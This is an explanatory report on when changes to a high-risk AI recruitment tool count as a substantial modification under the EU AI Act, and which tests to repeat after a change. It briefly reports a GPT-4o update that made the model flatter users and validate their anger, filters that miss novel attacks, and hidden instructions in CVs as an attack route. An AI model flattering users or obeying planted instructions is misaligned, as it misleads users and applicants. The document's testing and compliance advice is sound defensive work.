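| 3. Did the first assessment foresee or plan the change, and is the result within the limits it set? | Not a substantial modification | Go to 4 |
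| 4. Does the change affect compliance with the high-risk requirements? | Substantial modification | Go to 5 |
| 5. Does the change modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed? | Substantial modification | Not a substantial modification |

After a substantial modification, the system needs a new conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, this applies even if only the current deployer will use the modified system. For example, a system substantially modified for the one supermarket that already uses it needs a new assessment.

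Question 4 is the hardest, because the Act doesn't explain when a change "affects" compliance. A sensible reading is that it does when the provider can no longer rely on its earlier evidence for one of the requirements. If any movement in a test result counted, almost every new language model would be a substantial modification, including one that made the tool better. The rule would be nearly pointless if it covered only breaches of the requirements, since a provider can't lawfully sell a system that breaches them anyway. Recital 128 suggests a standard between these two, since it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

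The provider often can't answer question 4 without running tests. The recruitment tool's provider does its own conformity assessment, so once it has tested a new model thoroughly enough to show that the change is minor, it has done much of the work of a new assessment. The remaining work is mostly the formal review of the documentation and quality management system, and a new declaration of conformity.

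The provider decides whether a change is substantial, and nobody outside the company checks that decision unless an authority investigates. The rules are stricter for biometric systems that a notified body has assessed. Under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the system needs a new assessment.

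### Planning changes in advance

A provider can avoid some new assessments by describing future changes in the first one. Article 43(4) expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider pre-determined and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed them.

The recruitment tool doesn't learn from use, so this exception doesn't cover a planned replacement of its language model. The provider can rely instead on the general definition in Article 3(23), which excludes any change foreseen or planned in the first assessment. Although that wording doesn't expressly require the provider to have assessed the change, a provider would have only a weak argument that it is enough to write "we may replace the model from time to time". A conformity assessment is supposed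 to show that the system meets the requirements, and that sentence gives no evidence that the system would meet them with a model the provider has never seen.

For medical devices, the FDA has a more developed version of the same idea, called a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows an FDA-authorised plan can make those changes without a new application.

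The recruitment company could use this structure. Its plan might allow newer releases of the same supplier's language model, but not a different supplier, new kinds of input or new types of job. For each release, the company would repeat its accuracy, bias and attack tests. The tool would still have to shortlist at least 90% of qualified applicants and no more than 20% of unqualified ones, with separate limits for smaller groups. If a release failed, customers would stay on the previous one.

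The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the device goes on sale, but the recruitment company would approve its own. The company could write limits so loose that every update passed, and an authority might not notice for years.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but covers more later changes. Suppose the recruitment company needs six weeks for each new conformity assessment but only two to check an update against a plan, and that writing and testing the plan adds ten weeks to the first assessment. One update would then take 12 weeks with the plan and six without it. Three updates would take 16 weeks with the plan and 18 without it, and nine would take 28 weeks with it and 54 without. The company rents its model from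 a supplier that may release several versions a year, so the plan would probably save time.

A supermarket that changes the scoring weights is more likely to need a new assessment of its own if the provider has assessed only one set. A provider that has tested a wide range of weights spares all its customers that work.

The company may also want to try a new model on a few live vacancies before releasing it to everyone. Schnurr notes that such a trial could count either as development of the new version or as deployment of a modified system, which might need a new assessment before the trial. The Act's general exemption for testing before sale doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A cautious provider could run the new model in the background on real applications and hide its scores from the recruiters. The provider could then compare the models realistically without affecting anyone's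 chances of a job, but it would still have to comply with data protection law.

### When a customer becomes the provider

If someone other than the provider substantially modifies a high-risk system and it remains high-risk, Article 25 makes them the provider of the modified system. They then have to carry out the conformity assessment and the tests that support it. A supermarket could become a provider without realizing it, because its IT department may think of the work as adjusting some software.

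An administrator might switch off the filter for hidden text in CVs. The provider foresaw this change if it built the switch, tested the tool with the filter off for a day, and made the filter come back on automatically. If the supermarket's programmers find a way to keep the filter off permanently, they probably affect the tool's compliance with the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15. The supermarket could then become the recruitment tool's provider, even though it didn't write the tool and can't fully inspect it.

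The original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but remains the provider of the unmodified versions that other customers use. It must help the new provider, and under the Omnibus this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance. The Omnibus also introduced fines for breaching these duties and for a supplier's failure to agree in writing on the help it will give. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small companies and small mid-caps).

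Providers that have clearly ruled out high-risk changes are exempt from the duty to help, but this exception hardly suits the provider of the recruitment tool, because the tool is already high-risk. Schnurr points out that the exception may not fully protect even the maker of a general office assistant. Suppliers of components for high-risk systems have a separate duty with no matching exception, so a company that has banned high-risk changes might still have to help a customer that builds its product into a high-risk system.

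Schnurr also finds that the new provider has no direct duty to tell the original provider about the modification. The recruitment company may therefore keep sending updates to a supermarket whose version no longer resembles the one it tests. The company can deal with this by requiring customers, in its contract, to report changes and by refusing to install updates on versions it doesn't recognise.

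A company that retrains the underlying language model might also become the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* explains that this figure is only indicative. The company's status depends on whether it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A supermarket that adjusts a recruitment tool is very unlikely to reach that point, but the adjustment can still be a substantial modification of the tool.

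### Five changes to a recruitment tool

Schnurr tests these rules on a case very close to the running example. A retailer buys a high-risk system that a vendor has assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs, and the retailer's HR department then changes it.

In the main version of the case, HR uses the system to evaluate current employees for promotion. HR adds performance reviews and attendance data, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends whether they fit the job. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification, unless the first assessment anticipated them.

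That seems right, and the promotions alone would probably be enough. The Act lists decisions on promotion separately from recruitment, and Schnurr reads a move from one listed use to another as substantial. The new data and the video feature also make the vendor's tests a poor guide to how the system now behaves, since accuracy on written CVs is weak evidence of accuracy on videos. The video feature could create a worse problem, because the Act bans most AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace. If the feature judged candidates' enthusiasm from their faces, a new conformity assessment probably couldn't make it lawful.

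Schnurr then describes four smaller changes and leaves all of them open.

**More job roles.** The retailer uses the unchanged system for every job it advertises, including accounting and pharmacy jobs. The vendor assessed it for entry-level retail jobs, so the new use is clearly outside the assessed purpose. But Article 3(23) requires a change to the AI system, and here only the retailer's behaviour has changed. A new purpose is arguably itself a change to the system, since Recital 128 lists it as a reason for a new assessment. Under Article 25, a new purpose is also enough to make an ordinary system high-risk, without any change to the software.

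If the retailer only enters a different vacancy, this is probably misuse. The vendor should have considered that misuse in its risk management, and the retailer is breaching its duty to follow the instructions. If the retailer removes a block on other vacancies or rewrites the scoring criteria for accountants, it has changed the system, and there is a strong case that the change is a substantial modification. If the vendor starts advertising the tool for all jobs, it has changed the intended purpose and should reassess the tool.

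**Routine retraining.** HR periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. The change is not substantial if the vendor planned the retraining and every group stays within the limits. Suppose the tool shortlists 92% of qualified men and 92% of qualified women before retraining, and 96% and 88% afterwards. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is still 92%, so a test of overall accuracy would show no change. But the figure for women is now below the 90% threshold, so the retraining has affected compliance.

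It is doubtful that the exception for learning systems covers this kind of retraining. Recital 128 describes those systems as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions, but here someone in HR starts the retraining. The retailer would have a stronger case if it relied on the vendor's plan.

**New scoring weights.** HR uses the vendor's controls to change how much each criterion counts and lower the shortlist cutoff. The vendor probably foresaw this change, since it provided the controls, but it may have tested only the default settings. If a customer can set the weight of work experience anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the vendor tested only 40%, the vendor has little evidence about how the tool treats school leavers at 60%. It could solve this by testing settings across the range, including both ends, and blocking anything outside it. Customers would then have a good argument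 that the first assessment covered their settings.

**A replaced model.** The vendor swaps the general-purpose model inside the system for a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. Without a plan, this is probably a substantial modification, even if average accuracy has improved. The model produces the scores, so the vendor can't assume that its old test results on bias or hidden instructions still apply. If a plan covers such releases and the new model meets the plan's limits, the swap probably isn't a substantial modification. The vendor was already the provider, so responsibility doesn't move to the retailer.

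Article 3(23) does not depend on who made the change or whether the vendor knew about it, so an unannounced update by the model's supplier can count as a substantial modification. If the vendor can't get advance notice, it at least needs a way to keep the old release until it has finished testing the new one.

| Change | Main uncertainty | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Promotions and video analysis | Little, unless the vendor planned both | Substantial; the retailer becomes the provider |
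| More job roles | Whether a new use alone changes the system | Misuse if the retailer alters nothing; otherwise probably substantial |
| Routine retraining | Whether the vendor planned it, and the results for each group | Not substantial if it stays within planned limits |
| New scoring weights | Whether the vendor tested the whole range of settings | Not substantial within a tested range |
| Replaced model | Whether the vendor planned and limited the replacement | Substantial without a plan |

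Schnurr argues that routine changes should generally stay outside the rule, because companies that fear a new assessment may stop improving their systems. CERRE's members include regulators and companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series. Such companies would benefit from a lenient rule, but the argument is still reasonable, because a supermarket is no safer if it keeps using a two-year-old model that every applicant knows how to fool.

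### Small updates that add up

A lenient rule for individual updates can let small declines add up until the system falls below the threshold. Suppose the recruitment tool shortlists 92% of qualified applicants when it goes on sale, and each update lowers the rate by 0.4 percentage points. That drop is too small to show up reliably in a test with 2,000 applicants, so each update looks harmless compared with the one before it. After six updates, the rate is 89.6%, which is below the threshold.

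Schnurr suggests that the Commission could require periodic checks on whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, though this would add to the compliance burden. The provider can already use a simpler check, comparing each new version with both the version it originally assessed and the previous one. Article 3(23) supports this because it refers to the initial conformity assessment, not the latest release.

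### When another system's update causes the problem

A change to one system can cause harm in another that nobody has touched. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates how risky surgery is for each patient. Its risk rating feeds into a second system, which suggests doses of anaesthetic, and a third, which monitors patients on the ward for signs that they are getting worse. The ward system triggers alarms sooner for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones, so that nurses don't get too many false alarms. The fourth system uses the ward system's predictions to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

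The vendor of the surgical risk system recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned this update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendor of the ward system tested its alarms with the old risk ratings, so the alarms may now work less well.

Suppose the old version rated 300 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and the new one rates 200. The ward system now uses its later alarms for 100 patients who would previously have had the earlier ones. If 20 of them get worse, and the later alarms miss 25% of such cases while the earlier ones miss 5%, the ward system misses five patients instead of one. The bed system may then recommend sending some of those five home.

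Under Article 3(23), no change in this chain clearly counts as a substantial modification. The surgical risk system changed as planned, and the ward system did not change. One could treat the hospital's four systems as a single system, but it would need a provider, and the Act doesn't make clear whether that would be the hospital.

The Act's continuing duties are more useful here. Article 72 requires monitoring to include interactions with other AI systems where relevant, and Article 15 requires resilience to errors that arise from them. The vendor of the ward system should therefore track the share of patients who arrive with each rating. If the share with one rating suddenly fell from 30% to 20%, that would be a good reason to test the alarms again, even if nobody had told the vendor about the update. Being told would be better, but the Act has few rules on how companies in such a chain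 should notify each other. The hospital is in the best position to require notice, because it has contracts with all four vendors.

The recruitment tool could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the supermarket's personnel software starts summarising CVs before passing them on, the tool will score summaries, which its provider never tested it on.

### Whether the provider must repeat every test

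The Commission's 2022 guide to EU product rules, known as the Blue Guide, covers new conformity assessments for modified products in general. According to Schnurr, it does not require manufacturers to repeat tests or produce new documents for aspects the modification doesn't affect. They have to update the technical documentation only as far as the modification affects it. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

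The Blue Guide isn't binding, but it is a reasonable starting point because Recital 128 links the Act's rule to the established concept of substantial modification in EU product law. Its approach works well when the parts of a product are fairly separate. If the recruitment company adds a Polish version of its menus, it can keep its old test results on hidden instructions in English CVs. If the company switches to a new language model, it is much harder to identify what the change has left unaffected, and the company may need to run some tests to find out.

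The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, defines substantial modification in nearly the same way. Under the Commission's draft guidance on that law, as Schnurr describes it, the relevant factors are whether an update creates new routes for an attack, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission announced the final guidance on 27 July 2026 in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The final guidance covers substantial modification and contains 67 practical examples across all its topics, but it isn't binding either.

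These factors help in deciding when the recruitment tool needs new attack tests. For example, if an update lets applicants upload videos, they can hide instructions in speech or subtitles as well as in text. But an update can make the tool less fair to older applicants without making it any easier to attack, so the cybersecurity guidance isn't enough to decide every case under the AI Act. Schnurr similarly thinks the guidance is useful for the AI Act mainly because of its method.

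The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification under the AI Act. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them, but the Commission does not appear to have published them as of early December 2026. The Act sets no deadline for them. Until they appear, a provider has to decide each doubtful case itself, and it should write down its reasons before releasing the change.

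### Systems on the market before the rules apply

Older systems lose their exemption under Article 111(2) if their designs change significantly after the cut-off date. The final text of the Omnibus links that date to when the requirements start to apply. The law firm Orrick accordingly gives 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and the same logic gives 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Before the Omnibus was final, another law firm, Slaughter and May, read the cut-off as remaining 2 August 2026, which would have left a recruitment tool launched in early 2027 without an exemption.

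Orrick also treats a significant change in design as a substantial modification. Recital 177 of the AI Act gives this good support, describing the two ideas as equivalent in substance. But the definition of a substantial modification doesn't fit older systems perfectly, because it refers to the initial conformity assessment, which these systems may never have had under the Act. Their providers therefore can't rely on changes they planned in that assessment.

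Suppose the recruitment company launches its tool in November 2027 without a conformity assessment and replaces the language model the following March. It has no approved plan and no assessed version for comparison, so it would find it hard to argue that the replacement was routine. According to the Omnibus's recital on older systems, a provider that makes a significant design change must comply fully with the high-risk rules, including the conformity assessment. A company that had done none of the required tests would have to do all of them before releasing the new model.

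Some changes may fall outside this rule because they don't alter the design. If a customer changes a scoring weight with the controls the company supplied, the design arguably stays the same. It's less clear whether the rule covers a new intended purpose. The word "designs" suggests that new advertising isn't enough, but if the two ideas are equivalent, a new purpose should count, and it's safer to assume that it does.

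The exemption gives providers a reason to launch before the cut-off and then change as little as possible. This may save money at first, but it could leave customers with a tool that has known weaknesses. A provider that rents its model also can't count on keeping the design unchanged, because the supplier may withdraw the old release.

### Whether a provider can foresee unpredictable drift

A system that learns from use can change without anyone deciding to change it. For example, a later version of the recruitment tool might record which applicants a recruiter chose and adjust its scores for the next vacancy. If a store manager never picks anyone over 50, the tool may learn to give older applicants lower scores. The provider knew that the tool would adjust its scores, but not that it would lower them for older applicants.

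A change in the applications themselves, such as a new school qualification, does not change the system, so it cannot count as a substantial modification. The provider must still deal with any fall in performance under its continuing duties.

Learned changes can arguably be treated as foreseen because a provider can set limits on them without predicting every detail. A manufacturer can't predict exactly how a car tyre will wear, but it can specify a minimum tread depth and tell drivers when to replace the tyre. The recruitment company could likewise specify how far scores may move, test them every month and restore an earlier version if they moved too far. Article 43(4) would have little use if providers had to predict the exact result of learning, because the behaviour of a system that is still learning can't be fully known in advance.

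The argument against this is that Article 43(4) covers changes the provider has "pre-determined", and nobody can determine an unpredictable change in advance. If writing "the system will adapt to its users" were enough, a provider could excuse almost anything the system later did. Limits also cover only what the provider measures. The company might set a limit for differences between men and women, while the tool learns to mark down people from a particular housing estate.

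The more convincing view is that a provider can foresee drift if it sets limits in advance, has assessed the system across the range they allow, and can detect and reverse any change that goes beyond them. The provider doesn't have to know where within the limits the system will end up. Drift outside the limits is not foreseen, and drift that nobody can trace can't count as foreseen either, because the provider can't show that it stayed within them. Article 12 supports this reading, because it requires high-risk systems to keep logs that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification.

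*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. This goes further than calling for a new assessment, which wouldn't help if the agent's behaviour could change again, unnoticed, the next day.

The conclusion is strict, but it doesn't rule out every agent that learns. Agents are harder to limit than a scoring tool because they can start taking new kinds of action, not just produce different scores. A recruitment agent that has learned from past conversations might begin asking applicants about their childcare arrangements, which no limit on scores would catch. The provider could restrict the agent to an approved list of questions, save a copy of its memory every week, and log which memories influenced each message. If the provider can't do that, it could clear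 the agent's memory after each vacancy, so that the agent starts the next one in the state the provider tested.

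## Which tests to repeat after a change

A regression test is a test repeated after a change to see whether something that used to work has broken. The provider of the recruitment tool has to decide which tests to repeat after a change, whether or not the change counts as a substantial modification.

In ordinary software, testers can often tell from the code which tests to repeat. If a programmer changes the function that reads dates in a CV, a tester can look up which parts of the program use that function, rerun the tests for those parts and skip the login page tests. The Blue Guide's rule on unaffected aspects suits this kind of software.

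A language model uses the same large set of numbers, called weights, to produce all its answers, and has no separate function for reading dates or ignoring hidden text. Retraining usually changes most of the weights, and a tester can't trace which answers the changes will affect. A model retrained to judge bakery experience better may therefore also become easier to fool with hidden text.

One failed test also means less than it does in ordinary software. Muse, Briand and colleagues explain in *CASPER* (2026) that a model's outputs are probabilistic, so a version that is better overall can still fail cases that the old version got right.

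### How harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one task. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the examples were harmless and nobody intended harm.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often fine-tuning on ordinary data makes chat models comply with more harmful requests. They fine-tuned eight models to make 138 versions, mostly with only 1,600 examples each, and gave every version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138, the share of requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% before fine-tuning, and with 34% to 59%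 after the same short training on general instructions or code.

The effect depended on the data, but not in a way a provider could rely on. Training on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, yet in one model, OLMo-2-13B, the maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same maths problems substantially weakened refusals in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had kept refusing in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. Even if someone else's test of the same model and data went well, a provider therefore can't assume that its own version is safe.

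Chance also affected the results. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. The results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

The fine-tuned models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. A simple classifier built on the original model's internal activity could separate the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions. A tester who checked only for this internal distinction would have missed the problem, so the test has to check what the model does.

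These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the effect may be smaller in the large commercial model behind the recruitment tool. But that tool also has to refuse some requests, such as ranking employees for dismissal. If the company fine-tunes the model on past job applications, it should test those requests again, even though the applications have nothing to do with dismissals.

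Ordinary performance can also get worse. *ReCatcher* (2025) compared code-writing models before and after fine-tuning, merging or a new release. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing declarations and imports.

### When the same training gives different models

In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) studied how much repeated training runs differ. They use "recipe" for everything that determines the result of training except the random draw, including the base model, the data and the settings. They trained models to detect made-up answers, running each of 36 recipes 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. They counted a run as a failure if the model's balanced accuracy was below 70%. Guessing would score 50%.

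With one recipe, most runs scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 failed, several of them scoring near chance. The average was 88%, a score almost no run had. Of the 27 recipes with an average above the passing score, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

A company that retrains its model every month has to test every new version, because March's result is weak evidence about April's model. A failed training run can also be hard to notice. Choi and colleagues point out that a detector from a failed run may flag nothing, which looks the same as finding nothing wrong. If the recruitment company retrained its filter for hidden text and the run failed, it could take a week without warnings to mean that nobody had cheated.

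A training procedure that works reliably on one kind of data can fail on another. One procedure had no failures in 59 runs on questions and answers but failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogue. A provider that retrains separately for each customer therefore can't assume that the result for its first customer will hold for the others.

If the provider plans regular retraining in its first conformity assessment, it could also report how often the recipe fails. After 22 runs without a failure, it can say with 90% confidence that no more than about 10% of runs fail. After only five, the limit is 37%. In these experiments, 59 runs took between seven minutes and 2.6 hours, depending on the model, but 22 runs of a much larger model could be too expensive. Many of the models were small and old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of newer models.

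### Hosted models that change without notice

The recruitment company rents its model, so it may not know when the model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the online addresses through which customers use a model. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to different ways of starting its answer. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, but none at OpenAI's 19. When they asked four of the hosting companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they couldn't share details.

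A later method needs only the model's visible output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) used it to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The hosting company Together AI had recorded one of these changes in its public changelog, a redirect of requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Customers who hadn't read the changelog were using another model under the old name.

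The widely cited fall in the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly, from 52% to 10% over three months in 2023, is weaker evidence of change without a new version than it looks. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites it as an example of such change, but according to Chauvin and colleagues, the original study compared openly different versions.

The company that runs a model can also make it worse by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting.

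The one-letter check is worth running as an alarm, because a year of hourly checks costs about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices. When it detects a change, the recruitment company can run its own tests. The check can't show whether the change matters, since new hardware might shift the probabilities slightly without altering any ranking.

### Comparing two versions on the same 1,000 cases

Suppose the company runs the old and new versions of its tool on the same 1,000 qualified applicants. An applicant passes if the tool shortlists them.

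| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 890 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 70 |

The pass rate falls from 92% to 90%. If the company had used a separate sample of 1,000 for each version, a difference this small could easily be chance (p about 0.12). But it used the same applicants, so it can ignore the 960 whose result stayed the same and look at the 40 whose result changed. McNemar's test compares the two kinds of change:

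(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

The decline is almost certainly real. If the new version were no worse overall, new failures and new passes would be about equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time.

As with confidence intervals, the company should check whether most of the new failures come from one misread advertisement. It also has to run both versions on the full sample. If it used only the cases the old version passed, the comparison could show new failures but no new passes, and even an identical model might look worse.

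Someone then has to review the 30 new failures one by one, starting by running each several more times on both versions. If an applicant passes three times out of five on both versions, the result is unstable, but the update probably didn't cause the instability.

The rest may have something in common. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants have foreign qualifications, and 18 of the 30 new failures are in this group, with no new passes. The group's pass rate has fallen from 92% to 74%, while everyone else's has gone from 92% to 91.8%. The update has made the tool much worse for this group, although the average drop of two points looks tolerable.

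New failures matter even when the average doesn't fall. With 30 new failures and 30 new passes, McNemar's statistic would be zero, but 30 qualified people would still lose their place on the shortlist. Chishti and colleagues therefore propose a separate threshold for each category of risk, so that an improvement in one can't hide a decline in another. In a small trial with 25 programming prompts, they found that several Claude models stayed stable on database and login code but drifted on structured output. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds intuitively.

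### A retest plan by type of change

The table shows one possible plan for the recruitment tool. "Tools" are the other programs the system works with, such as the one that extracts text from CVs.

| Change | Functional tests to rerun | Stored misuse cases to replay | Fresh adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: a new release, retraining or a new effort setting | All, with results for each group | All; repeat the recruiter study if scores have shifted | Full search by programs and people |
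| Prompt: the company's instructions to the model | All automated tests | All automated cases | Automated search, plus a day of manual attacks on the changed lines |
| Tools: the CV reader or the link to personnel software | Tests of the connection and the whole system, including long and oddly formatted CVs | Hidden instructions and automatic emails | Attacks through any new file type or command |
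| Filters | Accuracy, and honest CVs wrongly set aside, for each group | All hidden instructions, disguised requests and age criteria | Full search by testers who know how the filter works |
| Data: reference documents, such as a list of foreign qualifications | Every case that uses the documents, and a random sample of the rest | Hidden instructions and age criteria | Instructions planted in the documents |
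| User group: a new country or less experienced recruiters | A new sample of that group's applications | Unread rejections with the new users; other cases in their language | Attacks in the new language |

New training data belongs in the first row, because it produces a new model. Replacing the software that searches the reference documents also needs a case-by-case comparison. According to *RAGFlip* (2026), earlier research has shown that search results can improve on average while getting worse for individual queries.

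The plan treats a prompt change almost like a new model because even one added sentence can affect performance. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the instructions for its programming assistant, Claude Code, that limited text between steps to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the release, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the line four days after adding it. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic promises to run a broad set of tests for every future change to these instructions.

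A new model can also cause trouble when users keep habits they formed with the old one. If it ranks applicants in the same order as before but scores everyone eight points lower, the company might move the shortlist line from 60 to 52, and the functional tests would pass again. But a recruiter who is used to rejecting everyone below 60 will reject applicants the tool has shortlisted with scores from 52 to 59. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that updates too small to need a new conformity assessment can still change how far users should rely on a system. Telling users about every update would overload them, so the paper suggests disclosing only updates that meet a set threshold. A new shortlist line should clearly meet it.

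When a company releases several changes together, it has to test them in combination. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had also gone well, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

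### Why replaying old attacks overstates safety

Replaying stored attacks shows whether an old weakness has returned. But the company has probably designed its filter to block those same attacks, so passing is weak evidence that the system can resist new ones.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives an extreme example. A filter called Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91% of prompts from public test sets correctly, but only 34% of 145 new ones. The new prompts may have been harder, but that can't fully explain the drop, since other filters lost less accuracy on them. Qwen3Guard-8B may have seen some of the public prompts in training.

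Testers usually keep only the attacks that worked, so a stored set may also miss texts that the old model ignored but that work on the new one. The recruitment company should therefore keep its failed attempts too and replay at least a sample of them after a change of model.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting the gap between success rates for known and novel attacks. For the recruitment tool, the report might read: "None of 200 stored texts worked on version 5.0, but in five days two testers found three new ones that did." Reporting only the result for the stored texts would make version 5.0 look safe.

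### Full retesting, selective retesting and monitoring

Selective retesting saves money but can miss failures. Suppose the company has 5,000 automated test cases, runs each four times and pays one cent per run, so the full set costs €200. Rerunning a random tenth of the cases saves €180. However, a new fault that affects 20 of the 5,000 cases has about a 12% chance of being missed, and one that affects five has about a 59% chance. Saving €180 does not justify that risk for a tool that decides who gets read first.

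A study with 60 recruiters at €200 each costs €12,000 before analysis, so the company can't repeat it for every changed sentence. It makes sense to run all the automated tests after any change that could affect the model's output, and to keep studies with people for new models, new screens and new kinds of user.

Selecting tests more carefully may help where they are slow or expensive. *CASPER* groups similar test cases, runs a few from each group on the new version, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. This found the affected groups sooner than random ordering did on every dataset and budget that Muse and colleagues tried. But they tested it on agents that fix software faults and leave long logs of their steps, while the recruitment tool produces a score and a few lines of text. Predicting which individual cases will get worse is harder. *No Universal Signal Predicts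 Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals such as how far an update had moved the model's answers, and found none that worked universally.

Monitoring after release can catch some of what the tests miss. Zhou recommends rerunning selected tests on the live system and raising an alert when a test that used to pass begins to fail. The recruitment company could run 200 stored CVs through the live tool every night and count how many pass the threshold of 60. This would also reveal an unannounced change by its supplier.

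A gradual release limits the damage from a bad update. If an update lowers the shortlist rate for qualified applicants from 92% to 88%, and 10,000 of them apply in the first two weeks, about 400 more will miss the shortlist. If the company releases the update for only 5% of vacancies during those weeks, the number is about 20.

But somebody still has to notice those 20. Users of ChatGPT and Claude Code could see bad answers and complain about them, but rejected applicants never see their scores, and a recruiter who reads only the top of the list won't know who is missing from it. Monitoring is therefore a weaker substitute for testing here than it is for a chatbot. For it to work at all, the company would need someone to read a random sample of low-scoring applications every week.
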